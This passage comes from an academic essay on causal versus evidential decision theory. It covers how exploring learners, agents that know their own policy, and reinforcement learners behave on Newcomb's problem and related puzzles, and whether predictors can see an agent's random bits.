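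The proof constructs a pair that does so. In most rounds both agents cooperate. In the rest, a shared random device makes one agent try out an action while the other plays whatever is worst for the agent being tested. When an agent tests defection, the other therefore defects too, so the tester earns less than it does by cooperating and has good reason to reject any hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff from defecting. P3 fails here because the other player's move is correlated with the random pick.

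## Agents that know their own policy

An evidential agent can also reach the causal answer through self-knowledge. The tickle defence relied on this in the smoking case, where a person who has noticed her craving learns nothing more about her genes by lighting a cigarette.

Ellery Eells proposed the tickle defence in 1982. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes it in causal terms, as a way for an evidential agent to imitate a causal one by holding fixed the variables that confound its action with the outcome. In Newcomb's problem there may be no feeling, such as a craving, for the agent to notice. The action and the prediction are linked through the output of the agent's decision procedure, so the agent would need to know that output.

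### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey, a leading defender of EDT, proposed a test that uses this knowledge. Deciding and acting are separate events, since someone can decide to take one box and then grab both at the last moment. Jeffrey called a decision *ratifiable* if the chosen act still has the highest conditional expectation when the agent supposes she has made that decision.

Suppose the predictor forecasts decisions with 99% accuracy but cannot foresee last-moment slips. Once the agent has decided, a slip gives her no further evidence about what is in the closed box.

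| Decision already made | Value of then taking one box | Value of then taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A decision to take both boxes passes the test, but a decision to take one box fails, because an agent who had made it would expect $1,000 more from taking both. Jeffrey introduced the test to bring EDT into line with CDT in cases like this.

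Brian Skyrms later argued that, on a reasonable reading, ratifiable acts are those CDT recommends to an agent who has already taken into account which act she will choose. An act *a* is ratifiable if E[U | do(a), decided on a] ≥ E[U | do(b), decided on a] for every alternative *b*. The agent first treats her decision as evidence and then compares the acts by their effects alone.

Some problems have no ratifiable decision of this kind. Suppose you and an opponent each lay down a coin, and you win $1 if the coins show different faces. Your opponent foresees your decision 80% of the time and tries to match it. If you have decided on heads, playing heads wins you 20 cents on average and playing tails wins you 80 cents, so you would rather switch. Likewise, if you have decided on tails, you would rather switch to heads.

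You can avoid this problem by deciding on a policy. If you decide to toss your coin, and your opponent cannot foresee the result, heads and tails are each worth 50 cents and you have no reason to change your mind. The philosopher James Joyce has defended the view that CDT governs an agent's beliefs about what she will do, and that any act consistent with those beliefs is acceptable. Results in game theory show that a ratifiable policy exists under fairly general conditions, because the best responses to a policy vary with that policy in a sufficiently regular way.

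### The theorem

A theorem from agent foundations applies this idea to EDT and CDT together. It rests on four conditions:

- The agent gives an action more than some small probability ε only if the action has the highest expected utility. An evidential agent uses E[U | a] for this, and a causal agent uses E[U | do(a)].
- Every action has a probability of at least ε.
- The agent knows its own policy when it evaluates its actions.
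- The policy is the only direct cause of the action.

Here ε is a minimum for each action, so for an epsilon-greedy agent with two actions it is half the share of exploration rounds.

Let *d* be the agent's policy and let *z*, as before, describe everything that affects the payoff and is not an effect of the action. The predisposition, the gene or whatever else lies behind the agent's choice can influence the action only through *d*. So *d* screens off the action from *z*:

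P(z | a, d) = P(z | d).

The agent already knows *d*, so it calculates

E[U | a, d] = sum over z of P(z | a, d) × U(a, z) = sum over z of P(z | d) × U(a, z) = E[U | do(a), d].

The minimum probability ensures that the left-hand side is defined for every action. Both theories now assign the same value to each action, so they allow the same policies.

With the predictor from the 2,000-round example, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under every policy. So if each action must have a probability of at least 5%, both theories allow only the policy of one-boxing 5% of the time.

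The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy works the same way. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copy follows the same policy but randomizes independently. If the policy is to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*q* and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 1. Defecting pays 1 more at every *q*, so an evidential agent that knows *q* will defect, even though it knows its opponent is a copy.

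The theorem does not tell the agent which policy to adopt when the theories allow several. Suppose an agent chooses box A with probability *p* and box B otherwise. A predictor puts $200 in A with probability *p*, and otherwise puts $100 in B. Choosing A is then worth $200 × *p* on average, and choosing B is worth $100 × (1 − *p*). If the agent must choose each box at least 5% of the time, both theories allow it to choose A 95% of the time (earning $180.75 on average), 5% of the time ($90.75) or a third of the time ($66.67). An agent that knows it nearly always takes B has no reason to take A under either theory.

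### Approximate self-knowledge

Few agents know the exact probabilities with which they act, so a second version of the result allows some error. The agent may be unsure which policy it follows, as long as every policy it considers possible gives each action a probability within a small factor of its probability under the true policy. The action can then shift the agent's beliefs about hidden causes only slightly, and the shift shrinks to zero as the factor approaches 1.

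The payoffs determine how small the error has to be. Suppose an agent thinks its chance of one-boxing is equally likely to be 50.5% or 49.5%, and the predictor fills the closed box only if the chance is 50.5%. The box is then full with probability 50.5% if the agent one-boxes and 49.5% if it two-boxes. One-boxing has an expected value of $505,000 and two-boxing $496,000, so the evidential agent prefers to one-box. If the two possible chances are instead 50.05% and 49.95%, both options have an expected value of $500,500. The evidential agent prefers to two-box only if its self-knowledge is more precise than that, while the causal agent prefers to two-box in all these cases.

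This version also replaces the strict rule of taking the best action with a continuous one, in which a small change in the agent's beliefs produces only a small change in its policy. In the coin game, by contrast, an agent that always takes the better option jumps from heads to tails as its expectations cross a threshold. Because the new rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is some policy the agent will choose if it believes it follows that policy. The proof does not guarantee that the evidential and causal agents settle on policies close to each other, although their rules can be designed so that they do.

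### What exploration contributes

The agent in the theorem already knows how the problem works, including how the predictor fills the boxes. It explores only so that its conditional expectations are defined. A causal agent doesn't need to explore even for this reason, because it can calculate the effects of an action it is certain not to take.

Without the minimum probability, an evidential agent could be certain that it will one-box. E[U | both boxes] would then be undefined, so the agent could not compare it with the $1,000,000 it expected from one-boxing. CDT would still reject the policy, because taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. An agent may be able to avoid this gap without acting randomly, by remaining slightly uncertain about what it will do, with probabilities that shrink towards zero but never reach it.

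The learner that satisfies P1 to P5, by contrast, needs no model of the predictor and no knowledge of its own policy, because it takes its estimates from the random rounds. P2 protects those estimates by discarding the deliberate rounds. An agent that knew its own policy could avoid the misleading $809,000 gap without discarding any rounds. If it recorded its policy in each of the 2,000 rounds and compared one-boxing with two-boxing within each phase, it would find two-boxing $1,000 ahead in both. It would still need P1, since an agent that never varies its action has nothing to compare.

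The condition that the policy is the action's only direct cause plays roughly the same role here as P3 and P4 do for the learner. Knowing the policy is not enough if something outside the agent can influence its random device or foresee the device's output. The theorem's framework also excludes cases such as XOR Blackmail, in which what the agent observes before acting depends on how it would respond.

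### Leaving things alone

Vassend argues that holding confounders fixed does not always reproduce causal reasoning. In his example, a computer works well apart from occasional freezes, and its owner, who has no technical skill, can either try to repair it or leave it alone. She reasons that leaving it alone will not affect how well it works and that trying to repair it will probably make it worse, so she leaves it alone.

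An evidential agent can't accept both premises if she expresses them as conditional probabilities. Suppose she thinks her computer has a 90% chance of working if she leaves it alone and a 50% chance if she tinkers with it. If she is 80% sure she will leave it alone, her overall probability that it will work is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Learning that she will leave it alone raises this to 90%. The overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities given each act, so if learning that she will tinker lowers it, learning that she won't must raise it. The increase doesn't come from a confounder, so holding one fixed doesn't remove it.

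A defender of EDT can accept this and say that doing nothing is good news only compared with the possibility of tinkering. Vassend replies that the agent then cannot base her prior probability on experience. If the computer has been freezing about once every three weeks, she should be able to give it a two-thirds chance of not freezing next week without first predicting what she will do. EDT's defender can also give her two separate probabilities, one for the computer left alone and one that takes her choices into account. According to Vassend, that distinction is causal, and a version of EDT that allows any conditional probabilities no longer differs from CDT.

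The objection is about how the agent justifies her choice and does not overturn the theorem. The conditional expectations still rank leaving the computer alone first, as the causal expectations do. An exploring agent would also get the two probabilities that Vassend wants to keep apart, since it would learn from the rounds in which it left the computer alone how often the computer works undisturbed.

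### Conditioning on the policy

A more serious objection for Newcomb's problem is that the theorem makes the agent evaluate the wrong thing. An evidential agent that chooses a policy should judge each one by the payoff it would expect on learning that it had chosen it. In the 2,000-round example, favouring one box earned far more than favouring both, so an agent that compared policies would one-box. A causal agent would do the same if its choice of policy caused the prediction.

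The reply is that an agent cannot compare policies this way while it knows its own. Once it is certain that it one-boxes 5% of the time, every other policy has probability zero, so expected utility conditional on any of them is undefined. The agent has to give up either its self-knowledge or the comparison. Someone who favours one-boxing will give up the self-knowledge, since agents that know they two-box do badly. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), a causal agent pays to avoid that outcome. Before the prediction, it buys a $300,000 contract that will fine it $2,000 if it two-boxes. It does this because the contract makes one-boxing the better act, and the predictor will foresee this. The agent ends up with about $700,000 rather than about $1,000.

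They mainly study agents that make several decisions in a row, and they distinguish two versions of EDT for such agents. An *action-evidential* agent conditions on its next action, and a *policy-evidential* agent conditions on everything it would do from now on. Neither knows its future actions. For a single decision the two versions are the same, and both agents one-box in Newcomb's problem. So conditioning on actions does not by itself lead to two-boxing, but it does in the theorem because the agent already knows its policy.

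Action-evidential and policy-evidential agents choose differently in a case about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later meet a kitten. Suppose that 10% of agents have the parasite, that 80% of those agents and 20% of the rest would pet a kitten, and that paying the doctor lowers utility by 1 while an untreated parasite lowers it by 20. The action-evidential agent puts its risk at 10%, an expected loss of 2, and pays the doctor. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten and takes this as evidence about its health before it has met one. Its estimated risk falls to 2.7%, an expected loss of about 0.5, so it does not pay. Conditioning on the policy therefore restores one-boxing, but it also leads the agent to skip a visit that is worth paying for.

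Everitt and colleagues also show that the action-evidential and causal agents agree when the agent is certain of the hidden state, though the policy-evidential agent may still differ from both. This matches the theorem, in which knowing the policy makes the remaining hidden causes irrelevant. But a modeller can also make the action-evidential and causal agents agree by moving all the uncertainty out of the hidden state and treating it as chance in the environment, without changing the probability of any observation given any action. The evidential agents choose as before, but the causal agent now agrees with the action-evidential one, so it would switch to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

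### Agents that predict themselves

It is unclear whether real agents can know their policies. A program might read its own source code, or an agent might learn from long experience how it behaves in a given situation. A decision rule could also search for a policy that is consistent with the agent's beliefs about itself. Logical inductors, idealised reasoners that learn to predict the results of computations, seem to learn their own policies without being specifically designed to. But many philosophers think that a decision theory should also advise agents with poor introspection, and EDT and CDT remain different theories for those agents.

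Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that must learn about themselves. Each agent assigns probabilities to *universes*, which are joint descriptions of how it and its environment behave. It updates these probabilities on both its actions and its observations, and it chooses actions by their conditional expected value. If it gives the true universe nonzero probability, its predictions converge on the truth, including its predictions of its own actions.

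Such an agent can still treat its actions as evidence about things they don't cause, depending on its starting beliefs. If it initially treats its policy and its environment as independent, it behaves like an ordinary agent that predicts only its environment. But if it thinks other agents may resemble it, its action is evidence about theirs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours such beliefs, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

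They illustrate this with two identical agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs given earlier, and care only about the current round. Each begins with some probability that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise it takes the other's policy to be an independent draw from the same range of policies. Let *b* be its current probability that the other is a copy, and *c* the chance that an independent opponent would cooperate. Conditional on each action, the agent expects

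Cooperate: 2*b* + 2(1 − *b*)*c*

Defect: 1 + 2(1 − *b*)*c*.

So the agent cooperates once *b*, its probability that the two agents are copies, exceeds one half. If *b* starts at 10%, the agents defect at first. Each round in which their moves match raises *b*, because independent players would sometimes have moved differently. *b* passes one half once a policy drawn at random would have had less than a one in nine chance of defecting in every round so far against a defector, and the agents cooperate from then on. If at least one ninth of the initial probability lies on policies that always defect against a defector, *b* never passes one half and the agents defect forever.

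Once they cooperate, each agent becomes nearly certain that it will cooperate in the next round, yet its choice remains evidence about the other's. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires stronger knowledge than near-certainty about an action. Because the agents' policies are deterministic, an agent that assigns a small probability to defecting is assigning it to a policy that certainly defects, which is very different from its actual policy of certain cooperation. If it turned out to be following the defecting policy, its copy would be too.

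An agent's small chance of defecting might instead come from its own random device. If the device makes the agent defect, the copy will probably still cooperate.

| Source of a very small chance of defecting | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents may be following a policy that defects | 2 | 1 |
| Each agent has its own random device | nearly 2 | nearly 3 |

The agents in both rows nearly always cooperate, so an observer who saw only cooperation could not tell which row applied. As the chance of defecting shrinks to zero, behaviour in the two rows becomes identical, but the expected value of defecting approaches 1 in one row and 3 in the other. An evidential agent that fills in its missing expected values by imagining a little uncertainty must therefore choose what kind of uncertainty to imagine.

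Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium, a stable pattern of play, that makes this choice explicit. When an agent's policy gives an action some probability, the agent uses the actual conditional probabilities of what the others will do. When the policy gives an action zero probability, the agent uses separate assumptions about how the players' policies depend on one another. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if, under those assumptions, a copy would also defect when the agent does. But if each agent explored in 10% of rounds with its own device, no action would have probability zero, so the agents would never use those assumptions. With both agents cooperating 95% of the time, cooperating would be worth 1.9 and defecting 2.9, so each agent would do better to defect, as the theorem implies.

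## What the predictor can see

P3 requires the random bits to be independent of the prediction. Whether this holds depends on how the predictor works, which most statements of Newcomb's problem leave open. She might judge the agent's character, read its code, or know which numbers its random device will produce next.

### Four predictors

Take the agent from the 2,000-round example again, which explores in 10% of rounds. Suppose it faces one of four predictors:

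- One is the predictor from that example, who knows the agent's policy but not its random bits. Bell and colleagues also work with a predictor who knows the policy.
- One foresees with 99% accuracy what the agent would choose by deliberating, and knows nothing about its random device.
- One foresees the deliberate choice equally well and also knows whether the agent will explore. She leaves the box empty whenever it will. Some versions of Newcomb's problem include a rule like this for people who toss a coin.
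- One foresees the action itself with 99% accuracy, whether deliberation or the device produces it.

The table gives the exploration-only estimates.

| What the predictor foresees | Agent's favourite | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | One box | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| The policy | Both boxes | $50,000 | $51,000 |
| The deliberate choice | One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| The deliberate choice | Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |
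| The deliberate choice, and whether the agent will explore | Either | $0 | $1,000 |
| The action | Either | $990,000 | $11,000 |

When the predictor knows only the policy or the deliberate choice, the closed box is full equally often whichever option the device picks. P3 then holds, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average. Predicting deliberate choices more accurately changes the estimated values of one-boxing and two-boxing by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

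P3 fails if the predictor knows when the agent will explore, because the bit that triggers exploration is then correlated with the contents of the box. The estimate for two-boxing is still $1,000 higher, since the extra $1,000 is always there. But both estimates are far too low for deliberate rounds. An agent that favours one box would earn $990,000 in a deliberate round, while its estimate from exploration rounds would be $0. If it were offered $5,000 not to play, it would learn to accept.

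When the predictor foresees the action, P3 fails in a way that reverses the ranking. Step 2 of the proof replaced P(z | b), the probability of a state given the random bits, with P(z). That replacement is invalid here because the box is full 99% of the time when the device picks one box and 1% of the time when it picks both. The agent still satisfies P2, using only its random trials, and it learns to one-box.

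### How small a leak is enough

A predictor might foresee the random bits only occasionally. Suppose that with probability *s* her prediction matches the agent's actual action, and that otherwise she draws it at random from the agent's policy, which one-boxes with probability *q*. In exploration rounds the closed box is then full with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* when the device picks one box, and (1 − *s*)*q* when it picks both. The exploration-only estimates are

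One box: $1,000,000 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

Both boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − *s*)*q* + $1,000.

Subtracting the second from the first, one-boxing leads by

$1,000,000 × *s* − $1,000.

The result doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. One-boxing does better once *s* exceeds 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so the predictor needs to foresee just over one action in a thousand. With the $1 and $10 prizes that Aryal and colleagues use, she would need to foresee more than one in ten.

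The calculation suggests that EDT can depart from CDT even when predictors are imperfect, although some people have concluded from the theorem about agents that know their own policies that this happens only in the extreme case of perfect predictors. An evidential agent that knows *q* and *s* would assign the values above, so it one-boxes whenever *s* is greater than 0.001, while a causal agent that treats the prediction as fixed two-boxes at every *s*. With Newcomb's usual sums, the theories agree only if the random bits are almost perfectly hidden.

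The predictor's overall accuracy does not reliably show which case the agent is in. Against an agent that one-boxes 5% of the time, a predictor who draws from the policy is right in 90.5% of rounds. If she also foresees one action in 500, she is right in 90.52% of rounds, and one-boxing becomes the better choice. The predictor in the table who foresees only deliberate choices is right in 94.1% of rounds, but two-boxing does better against her.

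A small leak is also slow to detect. If *s* is 0.002, one-boxing pays only $1,000 more on average, while the standard deviation of the payoff in each round is about $218,000. The agent would need about 380,000 exploration rounds with each option, or roughly 7.6 million rounds in all, before the difference was twice its standard error. Two-boxing's $1,000 advantage when nothing leaks would take just as long to detect. For most of its run, such an agent could favour either option by chance.

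### What high accuracy implies

A predictor can be right every time only if the agent is deterministic or the predictor has access to its random bits. The exploring agent takes its less favoured option in 5% of rounds, so a predictor who can't foresee those bits can be right at most 95% of the time, by always predicting the favoured option.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time against this agent. She errs in 1% of rounds, while the device picks each option in 5%. Even if all her errors fall in exploration rounds, the box must be full at least 80 percentage points more often when the device picks one box than when it picks both, so one-boxing leads by at least $799,000. The usual 99% accuracy therefore contradicts P3 if it covers every round this agent plays. It would not contradict P3 for an agent that explored in only 1% of rounds, because a predictor who always forecast that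 agent's favourite option would be right 99.5% of the time.

An agent that assumes P3 can lose heavily. Suppose it must name 0 or 1, and it wins 3 if a predictor named the other number and loses 1 if she named the same one. If the agent believes its random choices are unpredictable, it expects to win 1 per round. If the predictor in fact foresees those choices almost perfectly, the agent loses 1 in nearly every round. P3 is an empirical claim, and an agent that consulted its exploration record would find it false within a few rounds and stop playing if it could.

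### Code, language models and people

Computer programs usually get their randomness from a *pseudorandom generator*, which turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who has an agent's code, inputs and seed can compute every "random" choice in advance, but without the seed they know only the policy.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies the same distinction in games where one player can pay to simulate the robot that will play for the other. Simulating the robot's *mixed strategy* reveals the probabilities of its actions, while simulating its *pure strategy* reveals the action it will take. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating its mixed strategy gives the player no advantage, but simulating its pure strategy lets the player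 win every time.

In the main example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot or walk away, in which case nobody gains anything. If she lends and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, it takes $100,000 from her. When simulating the robot shows Alice only how likely it is to cooperate, lending is worthwhile for her as long as that probability is above 83.3%, so Bob has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more often than that. But at that rate she can't recover the cost of the simulation. They show that she then does no better than she would without simulation, and walks away. When she can foresee the robot's action, there is an equilibrium in which both gain.

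An exploring robot would learn opposite lessons from the two kinds of simulation. Suppose Alice simulates the robot every time, and it explores in 10% of rounds and starts out favouring cooperation. If she sees only its policy, she finds that it cooperates 95% of the time, so she lends. Its random defections earn $100,000 each and its random acts of cooperation $20,000, so it learns to defect, and she stops lending. If she foresees each action, she lends only when the robot is about to cooperate, so defecting earns nothing and it learns to cooperate.

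Language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, are a practical example. The model scores every possible next token, and in a common method the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had a second party recompute a provider's output with the same model and seed, and over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A predictor who knows the model's weights (the numbers set by training) therefore knows the policy, and if she also knows the seed, she can predict nearly every action.

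Recomputation sometimes fails because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of a model on the same input, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different outputs. According to *LLM-42* (2026), such mismatches are rare for individual tokens, but the text after the first one tends to diverge. Controlling the hardware and software removes most of the problem. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a test by its own developers that gave identical results across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, though a different type produced slightly different scores.

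Even without such control, the leak would usually be large enough. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens before choosing its boxes, each token matches with probability 98% independently of the others, and the predictor foresees the choice only if she reproduces the whole text. She would succeed about 0.23% of the time, more than twice the threshold. In practice she would often foresee the choice without reproducing every word.

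A human judge is more like the predictors who know the policy or the deliberate choice, because she may know someone's character well and still have no idea how a coin will land. But a "random" choice that a person makes up in her head is less protected from prediction than a coin flip. If she chooses each option half the time, a judge who guesses right 50.1% of the time is accurate enough for one-boxing to earn more on average. An artificial agent could protect its choices with a physical source of randomness that it consults only after the prediction. Against Newcomb's predictor, however, it would be better off publishing its random seed so that the predictor could foresee its choices. With 10% exploration, an agent that learns to two-box against a predictor who knows only its policy averages $50,950, while one that learns to one-box against a predictor who foresees its actions with 99%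 accuracy averages $941,050.

### Treating the prediction as an effect

One proposal, the *law of logical causality*, would make the causal agent behave like the evidential one when the bits leak. The law applies to agents that know their own policies. If learning that an event occurred would change the probability such an agent assigns to its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the action.

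Suppose an agent knows it one-boxes 5% of the time. If the predictor knows only the policy, learning that the box is full gives the agent no evidence about what its device will pick. Its probability of one-boxing stays at 5%, so the law does not apply and the agent two-boxes. If the predictor foresees one action in a hundred, learning that the box is full raises that probability to 5.95%, and the agent must treat the contents of the box as an effect of its choice. Its causal expectations then equal its conditional expectations, $59,500 for one box and $50,500 for both, so it one-boxes.

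The law normally doesn't treat the gene as an effect of smoking, because once a smoker knows her policy, learning that she has the gene gives her no further evidence about whether she will smoke. But suppose the gene acts after the decision, for example through a tremor that makes carriers reach for cigarettes they had decided not to smoke. Given the same policy, carriers then smoke more often than non-carriers. The law now implies that the agent should treat the gene as an effect of smoking and abstain to avoid having it, which is the advice that makes EDT look bad. The law's proposer regards it as a rough first version.

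The agent could distinguish the tremor from the predictor by changing its random device. If it tossed a coin and could act on the result, the link between smoking and the gene would disappear, and smoking would be 1 unit ahead, as in the randomised trial. A predictor who foresees the action however the agent produces it would also foresee the result of the coin toss.

### Causes found by experiment

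An agent that one-boxes after such trials has compared its options by randomized experiment, the usual way to measure causal effects. Whether it follows CDT depends on what counts as a cause.

*ACDT* describes a causal agent that learns its causal graph from experience. The agent considers possible arrows from its decision to every other node and works out which graph predicts best. After trying one-boxing and two-boxing a few times, it finds that a graph with an arrow from its decision to the prediction is more accurate, so it one-boxes. In harder cases such as XOR Blackmail, it may need more evidence to reject false arrows. The essay leaves open whether the arrow points back in time or stands for something else, such as the existence of a predictor. It also doesn't specify how the agent chooses its trials. If the agent chose them at random and the predictor couldn't foresee the random choices,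 the agent's record would show no link between its action and the contents of the box, and it would two-box.

*“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu, 2018) defends a similar idea with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and months of investigation turn up no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which gives the case the structure of Newcomb's problem. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, and either way the man saves tuppence by keeping quiet.

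Price and Liu argue that defenders of two-boxing therefore face a dilemma. If causes are whatever a rational agent can use to bring about its ends, we have to settle whether one-boxing is rational before we can say that it doesn't cause the prediction. If causes are defined in some other way, for example as always coming before their effects, a causal decision theorist has to explain why rational agents should follow that definition when people who ignore it reliably end up richer. The smoking case doesn't raise this problem, since Price and Liu accept that abstaining does not protect anyone.

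There is a good argument that the leaked trials do not reveal a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a useless drug and sees them recover because of the placebo effect. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery, even though she chose freely who would get it, because her act helps the patients by a route that bypasses the drug. A proper intervention on an action must affect the outcome only through that action. Random bits that the predictor can read fail this test because they also affect the payoff through the prediction. With a pseudorandom generator, the seed comes first and influences both the prediction and the action, just as the gene influences both cancer and smoking.

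On this account, someone who set the agent's action with a device hidden from the predictor would find that two-boxing adds $1,000. But the agent cannot run that experiment on itself if the predictor foresees everything it does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point about accounts that treat decisions as interventions. An intervention needs a source of variation that is independent of the other causes in the model, but the agent in Newcomb's problem should be confident that the predictor has foreseen its decision.

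Some philosophers avoid the issue by reserving the name "Newcomb's problem" for cases in which the choice does not cause the prediction. Price and Liu answer that a causal decision theorist may stipulate this in her own sense of "cause", but must then explain why that sense should guide action. An exploring evidential agent does not need to settle the question, since its estimates are the same either way. It one-boxes when the bits leak, and the definition of "cause" determines only whether a causal agent should too.

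## What learning agents do on Newcomb's problem

Some researchers expect any reinforcement learner to end up taking one box, because one-boxing gets it the money. Others regard reinforcement learning as causal by nature, because a learner's model of the world treats its actions as if they had no causes. The calculations so far do not settle this, because they compare average payoffs under a fixed policy or over a given history. A real learner changes its policy as its averages change, and a predictor who reads the policy then changes the payoffs being averaged.

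### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues study this situation in what they call *Newcomblike decision processes*. These are ordinary reinforcement learning problems, except that an action's reward may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action. In one of their examples, a self-driving car company picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving may well do better in the trial, because the drop in accidents outweighs the slower journeys. But once drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may cut them off more often, making journeys much longer than in the trial.

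In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy and fills the closed box with probability *p*, the agent's chance of one-boxing.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10*p* + 5 |

Under every policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But a policy that one-boxes with probability *p* earns 5 + 5*p* on average, so the average rises from 5 for always two-boxing to 10 for always one-boxing.

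Bell and colleagues consider *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of each action's value and use the estimates to choose. Their main theorem concerns learners that meet two conditions:

- In the long run, the learner almost always takes an action whose estimated value is at or very near the highest.
- If the learner's policy settles, its estimates approach the actions' true values under that policy.

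If such a learner settles, it settles on a ratifiable policy, one whose chosen actions are still the best given that policy. Suppose a learner settled on one-boxing while still exploring occasionally. Its estimates would approach 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, so it would switch to two-boxing. If it settles on two-boxing, its estimates approach 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so it does not switch. The learner can therefore settle only on two-boxing, for a payoff of 5.

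Common learning rules satisfy the second condition if rewards vary continuously with the policy, the learner tries every action infinitely often, and it adjusts its estimates by suitable amounts. A plain running average is one such rule.

The loss can be much greater than in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues describe a case in which one action always pays 1 more than the other, but both payoffs fall by 100 × (*p* − 1/2)², where *p* is the chance of taking the better-paying action. The best policy takes that action 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.50 per round. A learner that settles on a policy must take that action every time, and earns −24 per round.

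A second theorem covers learners that stop exploring, whose estimates may stay wrong for actions they no longer take. If such a learner settles on a policy, the actions it still takes must be equally good under that policy, but the others may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner may settle on one-boxing. The outcome therefore depends largely on how quickly exploration fades. If the chance of exploring in round *t* is 1/*t*, a learner explores about 14 times on average in the first million rounds and never stops exploring. If the chance is 1/*t*², it explores fewer than two times on average in total.

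A ratifiable policy is sometimes also the best one. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who knows the traveller's policy, visits each city with the same probability. Bell and colleagues simulate a variant in which avoiding Death pays 10, and meeting him pays 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which also gives the highest average payoff, about 6.7. Softmax learners reliably reached this policy if their choices became less random slowly enough. An epsilon-greedy learner with fading exploration can't settle on it, because such a learner gives nearly all the probability to one city.

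### A learner that never settles

The theorems do not guarantee that a learner settles. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who follows the same policy as the learner, with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Epsilon-greedy learners that explored 1% of the time kept switching actions, in phases that grew longer. They conjecture that such learners never settle in this game, even on a fixed share of rounds for each action.

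Newcomb's problem with the payoffs above can also keep a learner from settling on one option. One example is an epsilon-greedy learner that uses pooled averages, as ordinary learners do, and starts by one-boxing. It takes the option it does not currently favour with probability *e*, which falls towards zero slowly enough that exploration never stops. Once *e* is small, the closed box is nearly always full while the learner favours one-boxing and nearly always empty while it favours two-boxing. If we ignore the rare exceptions and let the learner one-box when its averages tie, its average for one-boxing stays at 10, and its two-boxing rounds go as follows.

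| Two-boxing round | Payoff | Average for two-boxing | Favourite afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exploration | 15 | 15 | Both boxes |
| Deliberate choice | 5 | 10 | One box |
| Next exploration, some time later | 15 | 11.67 | Both boxes |
| Deliberate choice | 5 | 10 | One box |

Exploring two-boxing earns 15 because the predictor expected one-boxing. The learner therefore adopts two-boxing, but the predictor foresees this and the payoff drops to 5. This brings the average payoff from two-boxing back to 10, and the learner returns to one-boxing until it next explores. Each exploration leads to only one deliberate round of two-boxing, so the learner two-boxes in about 2*e* of all rounds. As *e* approaches zero, that share does too, and the learner's overall average payoff approaches 10.

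The learner thus one-boxes almost always, but its policy never converges. It never stops exploring, and after each exploration its chance of one-boxing drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 for a single round.

This result agrees with two other theorems by Bell and colleagues about the share of rounds in which a learner takes each action. The first covers learners whose exploration fades away and whose shares converge. For these learners, all actions that keep a positive share must give the same reward when always taken. Always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so only one of them can keep a positive share.

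The second theorem concerns an action that the learner keeps exploring but whose share falls to zero. If the learner explores it almost only while favouring an action that keeps a positive share, then either the rare action's payoff when explored is no higher than the favourite's, or its payoff once adopted is lower than the favourite's. Two-boxing fits the second case, with a payoff of 15 when the learner explores it and 5 when the learner adopts it.

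A learner that starts by two-boxing usually settles on that policy, as the main theorem allows. Its average payoff for two-boxing is 5, and when it explores one-boxing, it nearly always finds the closed box empty and gets nothing. The exception is a learner whose first exploration finds the box full, which happens with probability *e*. Its average payoff for one-boxing is then 10, so it switches and usually ends up one-boxing in almost every round.

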